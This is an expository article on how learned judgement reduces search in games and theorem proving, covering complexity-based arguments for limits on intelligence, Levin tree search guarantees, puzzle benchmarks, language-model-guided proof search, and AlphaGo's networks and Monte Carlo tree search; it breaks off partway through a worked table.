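# How far learned judgement can reduce search in games and theorem proving

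## The claim that intelligence is the avoidance of search

In artificial intelligence (AI), search means generating possible moves or steps and testing where they lead. A chess program searches by trying out continuations before it chooses a move, and a theorem prover searches by trying out inferences that might lead to the statement it has to prove. The possibilities multiply at every step, so looking slightly further ahead can take many times more computation. Researchers have disagreed about the implications since the early decades of the field. Some think this growth limits what any intelligence, human or artificial, can do, while others hold that intelligence consists largely in leaving most of the possibilities unexamined. Neural networks trained to pick out promising steps have since given both sides results to measure, first in games and then in mathematics.

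### Search trees in a game and a proof

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game's search tree is a diagram of every possible course of play. It starts with a pile of five, branches to piles of four and three, and continues until each line ends in an empty pile. The tree has 20 points, called nodes, of which eight are finished games, called leaves. Generating the possible next steps from one node is a node expansion, the usual unit of search effort. Drawing this whole tree takes 12 expansions. The branching factor, b, is the number of options at each step (here two, or one when a single counter is left). The depth, d, is the number of steps from the start to the end of a line. A tree with the same b and d throughout has bᵈ leaves.

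With thirty counters there are 1,346,269 possible games, but a player need not search any of them if they know that whoever faces a pile divisible by three loses against good play. The opponent can always answer one counter with two and two with one, which leaves another multiple of three. From five counters, the winning move is therefore to take two. A program can use this fact in a policy or a value function. A policy gives each available move a probability, and a perfect policy for this game puts all the probability on the move that leaves a multiple of three. A value function estimates how good a position is without searching below it, and here it only has to check whether the pile is divisible by three. In AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the policy and the value function were trained networks, and both made mistakes.

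A proof can be drawn as a tree in the same way, with statements in place of positions and inferences in place of moves. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1975 Turing Award lecture by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, published in 1976, uses the example of a linear equation, such as 5x + 3 = 2x + 9. Subtracting 2x from both sides, then subtracting 3, then dividing by 3, gives x = 2, and these steps prove that x can have no other value. A program given only the legal operations, say five at each step, would face 125 sequences of three steps, few of which isolate x. A better program compares the equation with the target form, "x = some number", and removes the unwanted 2x on the right. It considers only one operation at each step, so its tree has a branching factor of one.

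### The argument for a ceiling

Most trees are less obliging. In a chess position there are roughly 35 legal moves, and 35² is 1,225, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead. The pessimistic argument generalises from this:

1. Many important problems, including planning, scheduling and theorem proving, require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
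2. Multiplying a solver's power therefore adds only a little to the size of the largest problem it can solve.
3. A much better mind is, for this purpose, a solver with more power.
4. So a much better mind solves only slightly larger problems, and progress in a subject such as mathematics has a ceiling that extra intelligence can barely raise.

The novelist Ramez Naam made a well-known version of the argument in guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross, disputing the idea that an AI could rapidly design ever more intelligent successors. Hertling (2014) wrote a rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, and Gwern quotes Naam's reasoning at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam starts from chemistry, where simulating molecules exactly is hopeless and the work required by even the fastest approximate methods grows with the square of the number of particles. If designing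 intelligence were that kind of problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

As Gwern points out, that figure oddly implies that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's updated text, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gives different numbers. The first successor is 40% more intelligent, the next adds 19%, and the gains level off at an overall doubling. Both versions rest on the square root of two, about 1.41. Under a square law, doubling design ability multiplies the result by 1.41, that gain yields a further factor of 1.19, and the product of these successive factors approaches two. The series converges because the calculation gives every generation the same amount of computation, but Gwern objects that a capable system could acquire more. In a follow-up post, Naam also considered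 exponential difficulty, citing the travelling-salesman problem (find the shortest tour of a set of cities), which he said is exponential "at least to find an exact solution".

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo have applied the argument directly to mathematics. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) treats the discovery of proofs as the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary statement follows from a given set of axioms. No algorithm can do this for every statement if the axioms are strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. An algorithm can decide the arithmetic of addition alone, but Michael Fischer and the computer scientist Michael Rabin showed that this takes more than exponential effort in the worst case. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* cites a 1974 address in which Rabin warned that quite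 short sentences may have no proof of practical length. Good judgement does not help with such sentences, because even a policy that picks the right branch at every node must follow a path too long for anyone to write down.

Adams (2026), an engineer writing on a venture firm's blog, draws a broader conclusion in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams argues that the hard problems of complexity theory limit any computational entity, however clever, and will limit a superintelligence as they limit people.

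All these theorems concern the general case, and mathematicians do not pick their questions at random. Dean and Naibo acknowledged that the questions mathematicians find natural might be easier than the average statement, just as testing a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 for primality is easier than testing an arbitrary number, because a special method exists. As evidence against this, their 2025 summary noted that automated methods had not yet settled any significant open question and had succeeded mostly through brute-force searches for some finite object. They added that brute force alone can never confirm a statement about every natural number.

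That evidence is now out of date. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in work with the AI model Claude. The proof came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The hypothesis was on Dean and Naibo's list of substantial open questions, and it is equivalent to a statement about every natural number. People had a large part in the result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in work of this kind. The theorems about the general case still hold, but they were a poor guide to which famous problems would stay unsolved.

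### Recognition in place of search

Newell and Simon started from the same exponential growth and reached a different view of intelligence. On their account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. A solver with limited resources shows intelligence by ordering the candidates so that real solutions come up early. It follows that "amount of search is not a measure of the amount of intelligence". A problem is hard because a solver that knew too little would need a great deal of search, but one that knows enough goes more or less straight to the goal. This contradicts step 3 of the pessimistic argument, in which a better mind is just a faster one, because knowledge shrinks the tree a solver has to search and speed does not.

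Newell and Simon's main evidence was human chess. Programs of the time searched trees that sometimes had a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters kept their searches small mainly by considering very few moves at each node, rather than by looking less far ahead. They could do this because they recognised patterns on the board. Newell and Simon cite an estimate that a master has stored about 50,000 patterns, each linked to suitable actions. A rare pattern can carry a great deal of information about what to do next, and recognising it replaces working out the consequences.

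A count of the branches a master examines at the board omits the years of play and study needed to learn the patterns. A network learns its equivalent in training, often from games or proofs that earlier searches produced. Where a network reproduces the results of such searches without repeating them, the search is amortised, meaning that the system does the work once and spreads it over every later use.

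One of Newell and Simon's two qualifications to their claim is that selectivity usually slows branching without stopping it. If a policy cuts 35 plausible moves to three, the tree still triples at each step, so it grows exponentially, though more slowly. Branching disappears only in highly structured cases, such as the linear equation.

Intelligence cannot reduce search when a problem has no structure to exploit. If solutions lie at random among the candidates, no solver can do better than any other except by luck. Opening a lock with 10,000 equally likely codes takes about 5,000 attempts on average, whoever is trying. For intelligence to help, the candidates must show some pattern, the solver must be able to detect it, and the generator must be able to act on it. The enumeration that remains when the searcher has no way to tell the remaining candidates apart can be called irreducible search.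 It depends on the searcher, because a pattern may exist that nobody has yet noticed, and a search that is irreducible for one solver may be easy for another.

They considered brute-force search an unpromising route to good chess, though they allowed that nothing in theory ruled it out. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, largely through the speed of its search. Programs can trade knowledge against search over a considerable range, so strong play alone is not evidence of how much of each a program used.

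### The mutilated checkerboard

A solver can also reduce search by describing the problem differently. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a puzzle that was already standard. An ordinary checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover it exactly. The problem is whether 31 tiles can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corner squares are cut off.

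A program could test whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed by trying every arrangement. It would have to follow every partial covering until it got stuck. The intact board has 12,988,816 different coverings, which gives some idea of the scale. Counting the squares of each colour answers the question without any search. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can cover the board.

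The colour argument saves more search on larger boards. A board of 100 by 100 squares has too many partial coverings for any computer to search, but the argument is the same length as before. It rules out all the branches at once, which a policy cannot do. A policy ranks the possible placements of the next tile, and since every placement eventually fails, even the best ranking leaves the whole tree to refute.

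Newell and Simon were wary of saying that this avoided search. They suggested that the search may only have moved from the space of possible coverings to the space of possible representations. Someone had to think of the colours, and might first have tried rows, corners or areas. They called the discovery of representations largely unexplored territory and had no way to measure how much effort it took. Still, the two searches need not be of similar size, because the search for a representation does not have to grow with the board, and the colouring can be reused once somebody has found it.

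### Gwern's reply to the complexity argument

Gwern breaks the pessimistic argument into eight steps, starting with the claim that most tasks are hard and ending with the conclusion that AI will have only small long-term effects. Gwern finds each of the first five premises questionable or false, and three of the objections directly concern search.

Theorems about hardness usually describe the worst case. On unlucky input, the sorting method quicksort can take time proportional to the square of the number of items. Merge sort has a better worst-case guarantee, but quicksort is usually faster. The gap between the worst case and practice is far larger for the travelling-salesman problem. The number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has about 386,000 digits, yet researchers have solved an instance of that size.

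Many users also do not need an exact answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation, which a delivery company may have no reason to pay for.

Gwern's remaining objection is that complexity theory ignores constant factors in speed. Better code and specialised hardware can make one solver thousands of times faster than another on the same problem. Where the work grows as the square of the problem's size, a thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times larger. In a tree with 35 branches at each node, it allows a search only about two moves deeper. Constant factors are therefore the weakest part of Gwern's reply in the cases that the pessimistic argument is about, and Gwern concedes that asymptotic growth eventually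 outweighs them.

A small lead can still have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 rated 3358. With that difference in rating, Komodo would be expected to score about 94% in a single game and to win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, slightly better odds at each step of a proof multiply into much better odds of completing it.

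The technologist Nathan Myhrvold wrote that provably hard mathematical problems would always leave work for people, and in the same passage gave chess and Go as games in which programs had surpassed them. Gwern also points out that both games are computationally hard in the relevant sense, so this kind of hardness did not keep programs from surpassing people. The reply is sound but limited, since a program can beat every human at Go without solving the game.

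### Computations without a shortcut

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram takes nearly the opposite view. In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, he calls a process computationally irreducible when no method predicts its outcome with substantially less work than running it step by step. He holds that such processes are everywhere, even among systems with very simple rules, and that science succeeds by working in "pockets" where shortcuts happen to exist. He bases this on many computer experiments and his proposed principle that almost all complex processes are equivalent in computational sophistication, not on a theorem about any particular open problem.

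One of the experiments used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Wolfram trained a network of about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples and tested whether it could continue patterns that were not among them. The network was mostly right where the behaviour was simple but missed the details where the behaviour was complicated.

Wolfram also tested search on a small problem. The rules allow a program to replace A with BBB, or BB with A, anywhere in a string of letters, and the task is to turn A into BABA, which takes nine replacements. A sequence of replacements is in effect a proof that BABA follows from A. A language model trained on valid sequences did well at first but then went wrong, sometimes taking steps that the rules forbid. Wolfram then restricted the choice to legal steps and trained a second network as a value function, to estimate the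 distance from any string to the target. Using its estimates, the program reached BABA after examining only part of the search tree.

Wolfram expected this success to fade at the frontier of mathematics. People design puzzles, games and competition problems to be hard but not too hard. Research questions have no such limit, so AI should run into irreducibility there, making it hard for it "to help too much". The experiments give that forecast little support, because the networks were small and one network's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram Science's *Implications for the Future of Mathematics* gives a more hopeful picture. It describes a proof as a path through everything that the axioms imply, and notes that automated provers usually find such paths vastly more efficiently than by enumerating all the consequences.

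By September 2026 AI systems were regularly solving research problems. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) now calls AI unquestionably useful to mathematicians, above all for connecting results scattered across millions of papers, since a machine can easily try a great many combinations. Wolfram sees the human contribution as imagining which questions are worth asking. This claim concerns what makes mathematics valuable, and it could hold even if machines found every proof.

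### Good answers, proofs and certificates

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three tasks that make different demands on search.

Mistakes matter least when the goal is just to find a good answer. A travelling salesman who wants a short tour can ignore nearly all the possible routes, and a wrong choice makes the trip somewhat longer. Superhuman play at Go is an achievement of this kind, and most of what Gwern says about approximation also concerns finding good answers.

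A finished proof must contain no errors, but the solver can make any number of wrong guesses along the way, checking and discarding them. It needs only one valid path, so the branches it never visited do not weaken the result. Proof search therefore suits a fallible policy well, provided that checking takes little compute and the path is short enough to write down.

To certify that an answer is best, a solver must show that no alternative is better, including those the policy skipped. A low probability from a network does not prove that a skipped route is longer. The solver has to check the alternatives one by one or find a proof that rules out many at once, as the colouring does for the checkerboard. Even the 0.0474% figure for the world tour depends on a proof of this kind, which gives a lower bound on the length of any tour. Such a proof may be extremely long, and most complexity theorists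 expect that some problems have no short one. Naam's remark about exact solutions applies to proving that a tour is the shortest, but much less to finding a good one.

A program can play a game well by finding one good move at a time, but to prove that a position is won, it needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so the proof is a tree. A perfect policy removes the branching at the program's own moves, but the proof must still branch on every move the opponent could make.

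## How much search a good guide saves

In a puzzle or a proof, unlike a game against an opponent, a solution is a single path through the search tree. The cost of finding it depends on how many wrong turnings the search explores along the way. One measure of this cost is the effective branching factor, B, which is the branching factor of a uniform tree that has the same depth as the solution and holds as many nodes as the search visited. For a search that visits N nodes to find a solution at depth d, B is the number that satisfies

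N = 1 + B + B² + … + Bᵈ

A search that visits a million nodes to find a solution 20 steps deep has an effective branching factor of about 1.92. Even if every position offered 50 options, the search visited only about as many nodes as an exhaustive search with two options per position. A search that never leaves the right path has an effective branching factor of 1. Small differences matter on long solutions. At depth 200, a factor of 1.1 means about two billion nodes, and a factor of 1.01 means about 640.

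### Levin tree search

The best-understood way to search with a policy is Levin tree search, which Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted from a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It relies on the path probability of a node, which is the product of the policy's probabilities along the whole sequence of steps leading there. If the policy gives 0.9 to one step and 0.5 to the next, the path probability is 0.45. The algorithm has four steps:

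1. Put the starting position in a queue.
2. Take out the node with the lowest cost, where the cost is the node's depth divided by its path probability.
3. If the node is a solution, stop. Otherwise expand it and put its children in the queue.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose the policy gives option X a probability of 0.9 and option Y a probability of 0.1. The algorithm expands the option with the lowest score, which is depth divided by probability. X scores 1.1 and Y scores 10, so it expands X first. If the policy splits X's probability evenly between two continuations, each scores 2/0.45, or about 4.4, which is still below Y's 10. After another even split, the next continuations score 13.3 each, so the algorithm expands Y. It explores a likely branch first but returns to an unlikely one when the policy gives little guidance within the likely one.

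Including depth in the formula makes the cost rise along every path. With probability alone, the search would follow an endless chain forever if the policy were certain of every step, because the path probability would never fall.

This rule guarantees that the search visits at most 1 + d/π nodes to reach a solution with depth d and path probability π. The solution's cost is C = d/π, and the algorithm reaches it before expanding any node that costs more than C. In the tree of nodes visited by then, a leaf with depth dᵢ and path probability πᵢ costs at most C, so dᵢ is at most πᵢ × C. The leaves' probabilities sum to at most 1, because each node divides its own probability among its children, so the leaves' depths sum to at most C. Every visited node except the root lies on the path to some leaf, so there are at most C such nodes, and counting the root gives 1 + d/π. *Levin Tree Search with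 Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) gives the bound in this form.

No other algorithm can improve much on this in general. Orseau and Lelis (2021) proved it in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, using a tree that splits at the root into several long chains, each with its own probability. An algorithm may explore the chains in any order. Orseau and Lelis stop it at some point after it has entered all of them, pick the chain with the smallest ratio of depth reached to probability, and place the solution two steps beyond the last node expanded there. The depth reached on every chain is at least that smallest ratio times the chain's probability. Summed over the chains, this means the algorithm has already expanded at least (d − 2)/π nodes. An algorithm can still do better on a particular tree, but only by using structure that the policy has missed.

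Both bounds apply to problems with one player and predictable steps, such as sliding-tile puzzles and formal proofs, and not to contests.

The upper bound also counts only one solution, which can make Levin tree search a poor choice when there are many. Suppose half the leaves of a binary tree of depth d are solutions, and the policy gives every branch equal probability. Levin tree search searches all the shallower levels before it reaches a leaf, so it expands at least 2ᵈ nodes. A program that repeatedly samples paths from root to leaf using the policy's probabilities succeeds on half its attempts, so it needs only a few, provided it knows roughly how deep to go.

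### The price of an uncertain step

If the policy gives every correct step a probability p, the path probability π is pᵈ and the bound is d/pᵈ, which grows with depth much like a tree with branching factor 1/p. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) refined the bound by replacing d/π with the sum of 1/π over all the nodes on the path, which avoids counting shared ancestors repeatedly. When p is constant, the sum is 1 + 1/p + (1/p)² + … + (1/p)ᵈ, exactly the number of nodes in a uniform tree with branching factor 1/p. The effective branching factor is therefore at most 1/p, however many options each position offers.

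With 50 options at each step, a full tree of depth 20 has about 10³⁴ leaves. The table gives the simpler bound, d/pᵈ, for policies of different quality.

| Probability of each correct step | 1/p | Bound at depth 20 | Bound at depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (no preference among 50 options) | 50 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 10³⁴² |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 million | 3 × 10⁶² |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 165 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 24 | 1,490 |

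If a policy gives the right step a probability of 0.5 each time, an ordinary computer can finish a search at depth 20 that would otherwise be impossible. At a probability of 0.9, the search is trivial. But the work still grows exponentially with depth, and with the 0.9 policy a solution ten times longer may take almost two billion times as much work.

To prevent this, the error per step has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d. An error of 0.1 at depth 20, 0.01 at depth 200 and 0.001 at depth 2,000 gives bounds of about 165, 1,490 and 14,800, so the bound grows only about as fast as the length of the solution. If the error rate stays fixed, however small, the search becomes impractical for long enough problems.

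The same calculation is easier to follow in bits. A step that the policy gives probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 for 0.9 and 5.6 for one in fifty. The bound is d × 2ᵇ, where b is the sum of the bits along the path. A 20-step solution totals 113 bits with no guidance (p = 1/50) and 3 bits at p = 0.9, while a 200-step solution at p = 0.9 totals 30. Removing one bit from the total halves the bound. Standard language-model training already minimises this total over example solutions, where it is called cross-entropy loss.

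Real policies are better at some steps than others, and a single bad judgement can account for most of the search. A correct step with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits, which multiplies the bound by a thousand even if the policy is certain of every other step. If a correct step has a probability of zero, the search never finds the solution. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggested in 2018 mixing the trained policy with a uniform one. If the mixture gives equal weight to the path probabilities of both, its bound is at most twice that of whichever policy is better for the problem.

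### Dividing a long problem into short ones

Suppose a proof of 200 steps passes through ten lemmas, each 20 steps after the last. If the prover knows the lemmas in advance and can check each one as soon as it is proved, it can run ten separate searches. At p = 0.9 these take about 1,650 expansions in total, compared with 3 × 10¹¹ for a single search. The single search is so much larger because every wrong turning early in the proof can combine with every possible continuation, which multiplies the work of the parts together. With separate searches, the prover can discard all earlier alternatives once it has established a lemma, so the total work is just the sum of the work for each part.

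In the example, somebody has already supplied the right lemmas, and finding them may be the hardest part. The 2024 paper by Orseau and colleagues covers the case where the searcher has only hints. Their algorithm, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), in effect starts a new Levin search at every node it visits. A function called a rerooter gives each node a weight, and the algorithm divides its effort among the searches in proportion to these weights. A node might get a large weight because the program has just proved a promising lemma or passed a bottleneck.

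In the best case, the guide identifies q nodes that divide the solution path into equal parts. A search that would have taken T steps then takes about q times the q-th root of T, up to a constant factor. With ten nodes, a search of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, falls to roughly 10,000.

Misleading hints reduce the saving. In the paper's main example, a binary tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, one of which is the solution. Halfway down, 1,000 nodes are marked as clues, and the solution lies below one of them. The program can recognise a clue only when it reaches it. A simple method is to search the top half of the tree for all the clues and then search below each in turn, which takes about 1001 × 2⁵¹ visits in the worst case. Plain Levin tree search cannot use the clues and may need 2⁹⁹ visits. The clues make the search more than a hundred billion times shorter, but it still takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ visits.

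The same paper also proves a limit on how much clues can reduce search. Suppose there are q clues, counting the root, each at most a steps below another, and the solution is equally likely to be at any node within a steps below a clue. The solution then has at least (q + 1) × 2ᵃ − 1 possible locations. Any algorithm must visit at least (q + 1) × 2ᵃ⁻¹ nodes on average, even if it is given the location of every clue at the start. Clues therefore cannot remove the search between one clue and the next, and false clues raise the minimum number of visits as much as true ones do.

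√LTS can fail to find the solution if there are infinitely many clues and it gives them all equal weight. Giving later clues progressively less weight solves this problem. It also keeps the guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the one for plain Levin tree search, which limits the harm bad clues can do.

### What a value function adds

A value function, which in a puzzle estimates the distance to a solution, helps a program compare nodes in distant parts of the tree. Orseau and Lelis's policy-guided heuristic search multiplies each node's Levin cost by a factor of 1 or more, based on an estimate of the work remaining below that node.

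The clearest example combines a perfect value function with an uninformative policy. A binary tree has one solution, placed at random at depth d, and the policy gives both options at every node a probability of 0.5. The extra factor is 1 on the path to the solution and infinite everywhere else, so the program expands only the d + 1 nodes on that path. At depth 20, it expands 21 nodes in a tree with more than a million leaves.

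An imperfect value function lowers the bound when the factor is large on the wrong branches and raises it when the factor is large on the path to the solution. If a node on that path wrongly receives a factor of 1,000, the program may do up to 1,000 times as much work elsewhere before trying it. Adding the value function doesn't weaken the policy's guarantee if the estimate never exceeds the true cost of reaching a solution, but learned estimates seldom come with that assurance.

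Misleading values can do far more damage in Monte Carlo tree search, the family of algorithms used in AlphaGo, which concentrates on the moves that have produced the best results so far. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) studies a common version called UCT on a tree where the early rewards point away from the best leaf. The time UCT needs to recover grows at least doubly exponentially with the tree's depth, while the time needed to try every leaf grows only exponentially, so the guidance is much worse than none. UCT can take longer than trying every leaf because it visits the same leaves repeatedly and waits longer and longer before returning to branches that have looked poor. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extends the analysis to AlphaGo's search rule. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they are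 little evidence of how often a trained value function goes wrong in this way.

### Tests on puzzles

Sokoban is a common test for these algorithms. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2018 Orseau and colleagues trained a policy network by trial and error and tested it on 1,000 levels with four boxes each. A single attempt that followed the network's probabilities solved about 65% of levels. Levin tree search with the same network solved all of them, using 6.6 million expansions in total. The same search with a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level solved 88 levels and used 94 million.

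The number of expansions varied greatly from level to level. The program solved 95% of the levels with an average of about 168 expansions each, but two levels accounted for 3.9 million of the total. The theory predicts this when a policy occasionally gives a necessary move a very low probability. Mixing in 1% of a uniform policy reduced the total to 5 million. LAMA, a conventional planner with no trained network, needed 3.2 million, because it did better on the few hardest levels.

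Training the network took 3.5 billion steps, about 500 times as many as the search used in the test. This is amortised search, which saves steps overall only if the network is used on many levels.

A value function helped on some puzzles much more than others. Orseau and Lelis started with untrained networks, and their program solved the puzzles it could, trained on those solutions and tried again. On Sokoban, adding a value function reduced the average number of expansions from 2,640 to 1,522. On puzzles from the video game *The Witness*, one way of using the value function reduced the average from 520 to 408, and another raised it to 782. The effect was largest on the 24-tile sliding puzzle, where Levin tree search with a policy alone solved 9 of 1,000 test puzzles and the best version with a value function solved them all, in 2,867 expansions on average.

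A poor policy had caused the weak result on sliding tiles. In 2023 Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simpler statistical model, which combines predictions from small parts of the position, and trained it to directly minimise the search bound. Levin tree search then solved every sliding puzzle without a value function, though it needed about 5,700 expansions on average.

The same method solved scrambled Rubik's cubes by expanding an average of 498 nodes. The solutions averaged 82 moves, which implies an effective branching factor of about 1.04 in a puzzle with 12 moves at every position. An earlier system, DeepCubeA, expanded about 600,000 nodes, but its solutions averaged only 21.5 moves because it was designed to make them as short as possible. Much of the saving in search came from accepting solutions almost four times as long.

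*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first three learned versions of rerooting. One groups the positions seen so far into clusters, such as the rooms of a maze, and gives more weight to those in small clusters. Another gives more weight to positions that a value function estimates to be close to the goal, and a hybrid adds the two weights. In CraftWorld, a game about making objects from raw materials, the hybrid needed 1,348 expansions on average, compared with 306,224 for plain Levin tree search. Some of the difference between methods comes from training, because those that failed to finish it were tested with policies that had learned little.

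Rerooting gave almost no benefit in Sokoban. The hybrid rerooter needed 1,736 expansions, compared with 1,914 for plain Levin tree search and about 2,600 for each of the other two rerooters. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban positions do not fall into clear clusters. They also found that the value-based rerooter was less stable on puzzles with dead ends, apparently because it sometimes searched misleading parts of the tree too heavily.

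### Language models as the policy

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it generates, so it can serve as the policy in Levin tree search without further training. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) used small models to generate up to three options for the next reasoning step, each a short piece of text. The program then extended the partial solution with the lowest ratio of depth to path probability. They compared this with depth-first search, which follows one promising branch to its end before trying another.

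On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 70.4% with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. The advantage was smaller in many other tests. On problems that involve rearranging stacks of blocks, the same model's success rate with Levin tree search fell from 33.3% for two-step problems to 6.5% for twelve-step ones. The guarantee is also weaker here, because it covers only the steps the model proposes. If none of the three steps it proposes is right, changing the search order cannot help. The program also stops at the first complete answer, which may be wrong.

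Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so a search that uses it can't mistake a wrong proof for a right one. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition on which a search guided by a value function found a proof after expanding 5 nodes, while a random search needed 45. The value function scored starting afresh higher than repairing earlier attempts. This is only one problem, so it gives little idea of the usual saving.

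In *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) ran a larger test on 458 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. The known proofs were two to five tactics long, where a tactic is a command that turns a goal into simpler ones. They asked whether a model should be trained differently if it will guide a search. Standard training rewards higher probability on every correct tactic, but a search can try several tactics at the same point. If the right one has a probability of 0.5, five independent tries will include it 97% of the time, so raising its probability further gains little. Training helps the search more if it concentrates on the tactics the model is still likely to miss.

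A model trained on this principle proved three to five percentage points more of the theorems than the standard model under each of the six search methods tested, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. With best-first search and a budget of 256 expansions, it proved 26.9% of the theorems, compared with 23.8% for the standard model. Even with short proofs and a trained guide, this 7-billion-parameter model failed to prove most of the theorems.

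One reason is that a wrong tactic can use up more than one expansion. Lean rejects an illegal tactic at once, but a legal but unhelpful tactic opens a new branch that the program may explore for some time. Ousherovitch and Tewari estimate the effect with a simple model in which every wrong choice uses up the same number of expansions before the search returns to the right path. If that number is ten, a budget of 256 expansions for a five-step proof is equivalent to only about 30 expansions when each wrong choice uses one. A larger budget can make up for these detours, but it doesn't help if the search never returns to the right path.

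## Go: AlphaGo and its successors

Two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a Go board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives estimates of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. A uniform tree with these dimensions has about 10³⁶⁰ leaves for Go and 10¹²⁴ for chess.

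Computers took almost two decades after Deep Blue's victory at chess to beat top players at Go, mainly because Go positions are harder to evaluate. Neither game can be searched to the end, so a program looks a limited number of moves ahead and then applies a value function. In Deep Blue's day people wrote chess value functions by hand, usually starting from the pieces each side had left. Counting pieces is little help in Go, where all the stones are alike and a group can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on a fight that may not end for another fifty moves. Many researchers thought a good value function for Go was out of reach. Go's larger branching factor also made search harder, since looking four moves ahead means up to 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

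The best Go programs before AlphaGo used rollouts to evaluate positions. In a rollout, the program plays the game to the end with quick, partly random moves and records who won. The average result of thousands of rollouts gives a rough estimate of how good the position is. By 2015 this method had brought the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen to the level of strong amateurs.

### The policy and value networks

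AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, kept the rollouts and added trained networks. The team first trained a policy network on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human player had chosen. On positions held back from training, the network's top-ranked move matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system and about 0.4% for a random guess.

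A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations before every move. The network ran no simulations and picked each move from its probabilities.

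The network did have some help with one kind of lookahead, the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The outcome can depend on a single stone at the far side. A small hand-written search worked out the ladders in advance and gave the network the results as part of its input.

When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was about twice as large on new positions (0.37) as on those it had trained on (0.19). Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so a whole game contains little independent information. The team therefore had the improved policy play 30 million games and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as in training.

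In another case of amortised search, one evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out games with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search combines these judgements. It builds a search tree unevenly, extending the parts that look most useful. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each node until the simulation reaches the edge of the tree.
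2. Add a new position to the tree, and use the policy network to give each legal move there a probability. AlphaGo waited until a move had about 40 visits before adding the position it led to.
3. Estimate who is winning. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.
4. Go back along the path and update the visit count and average value of every move on it.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The score in the first stage is

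score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's probability under the policy, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves at the node. The constant c sets how much weight the policy gets. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as n grows.

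Suppose a position has three moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that c is 1, and that all three moves look equally good. After 16 simulations the rule has produced these visits:

| Move | Probability | Visits | Bonus for the next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.218 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.200 |

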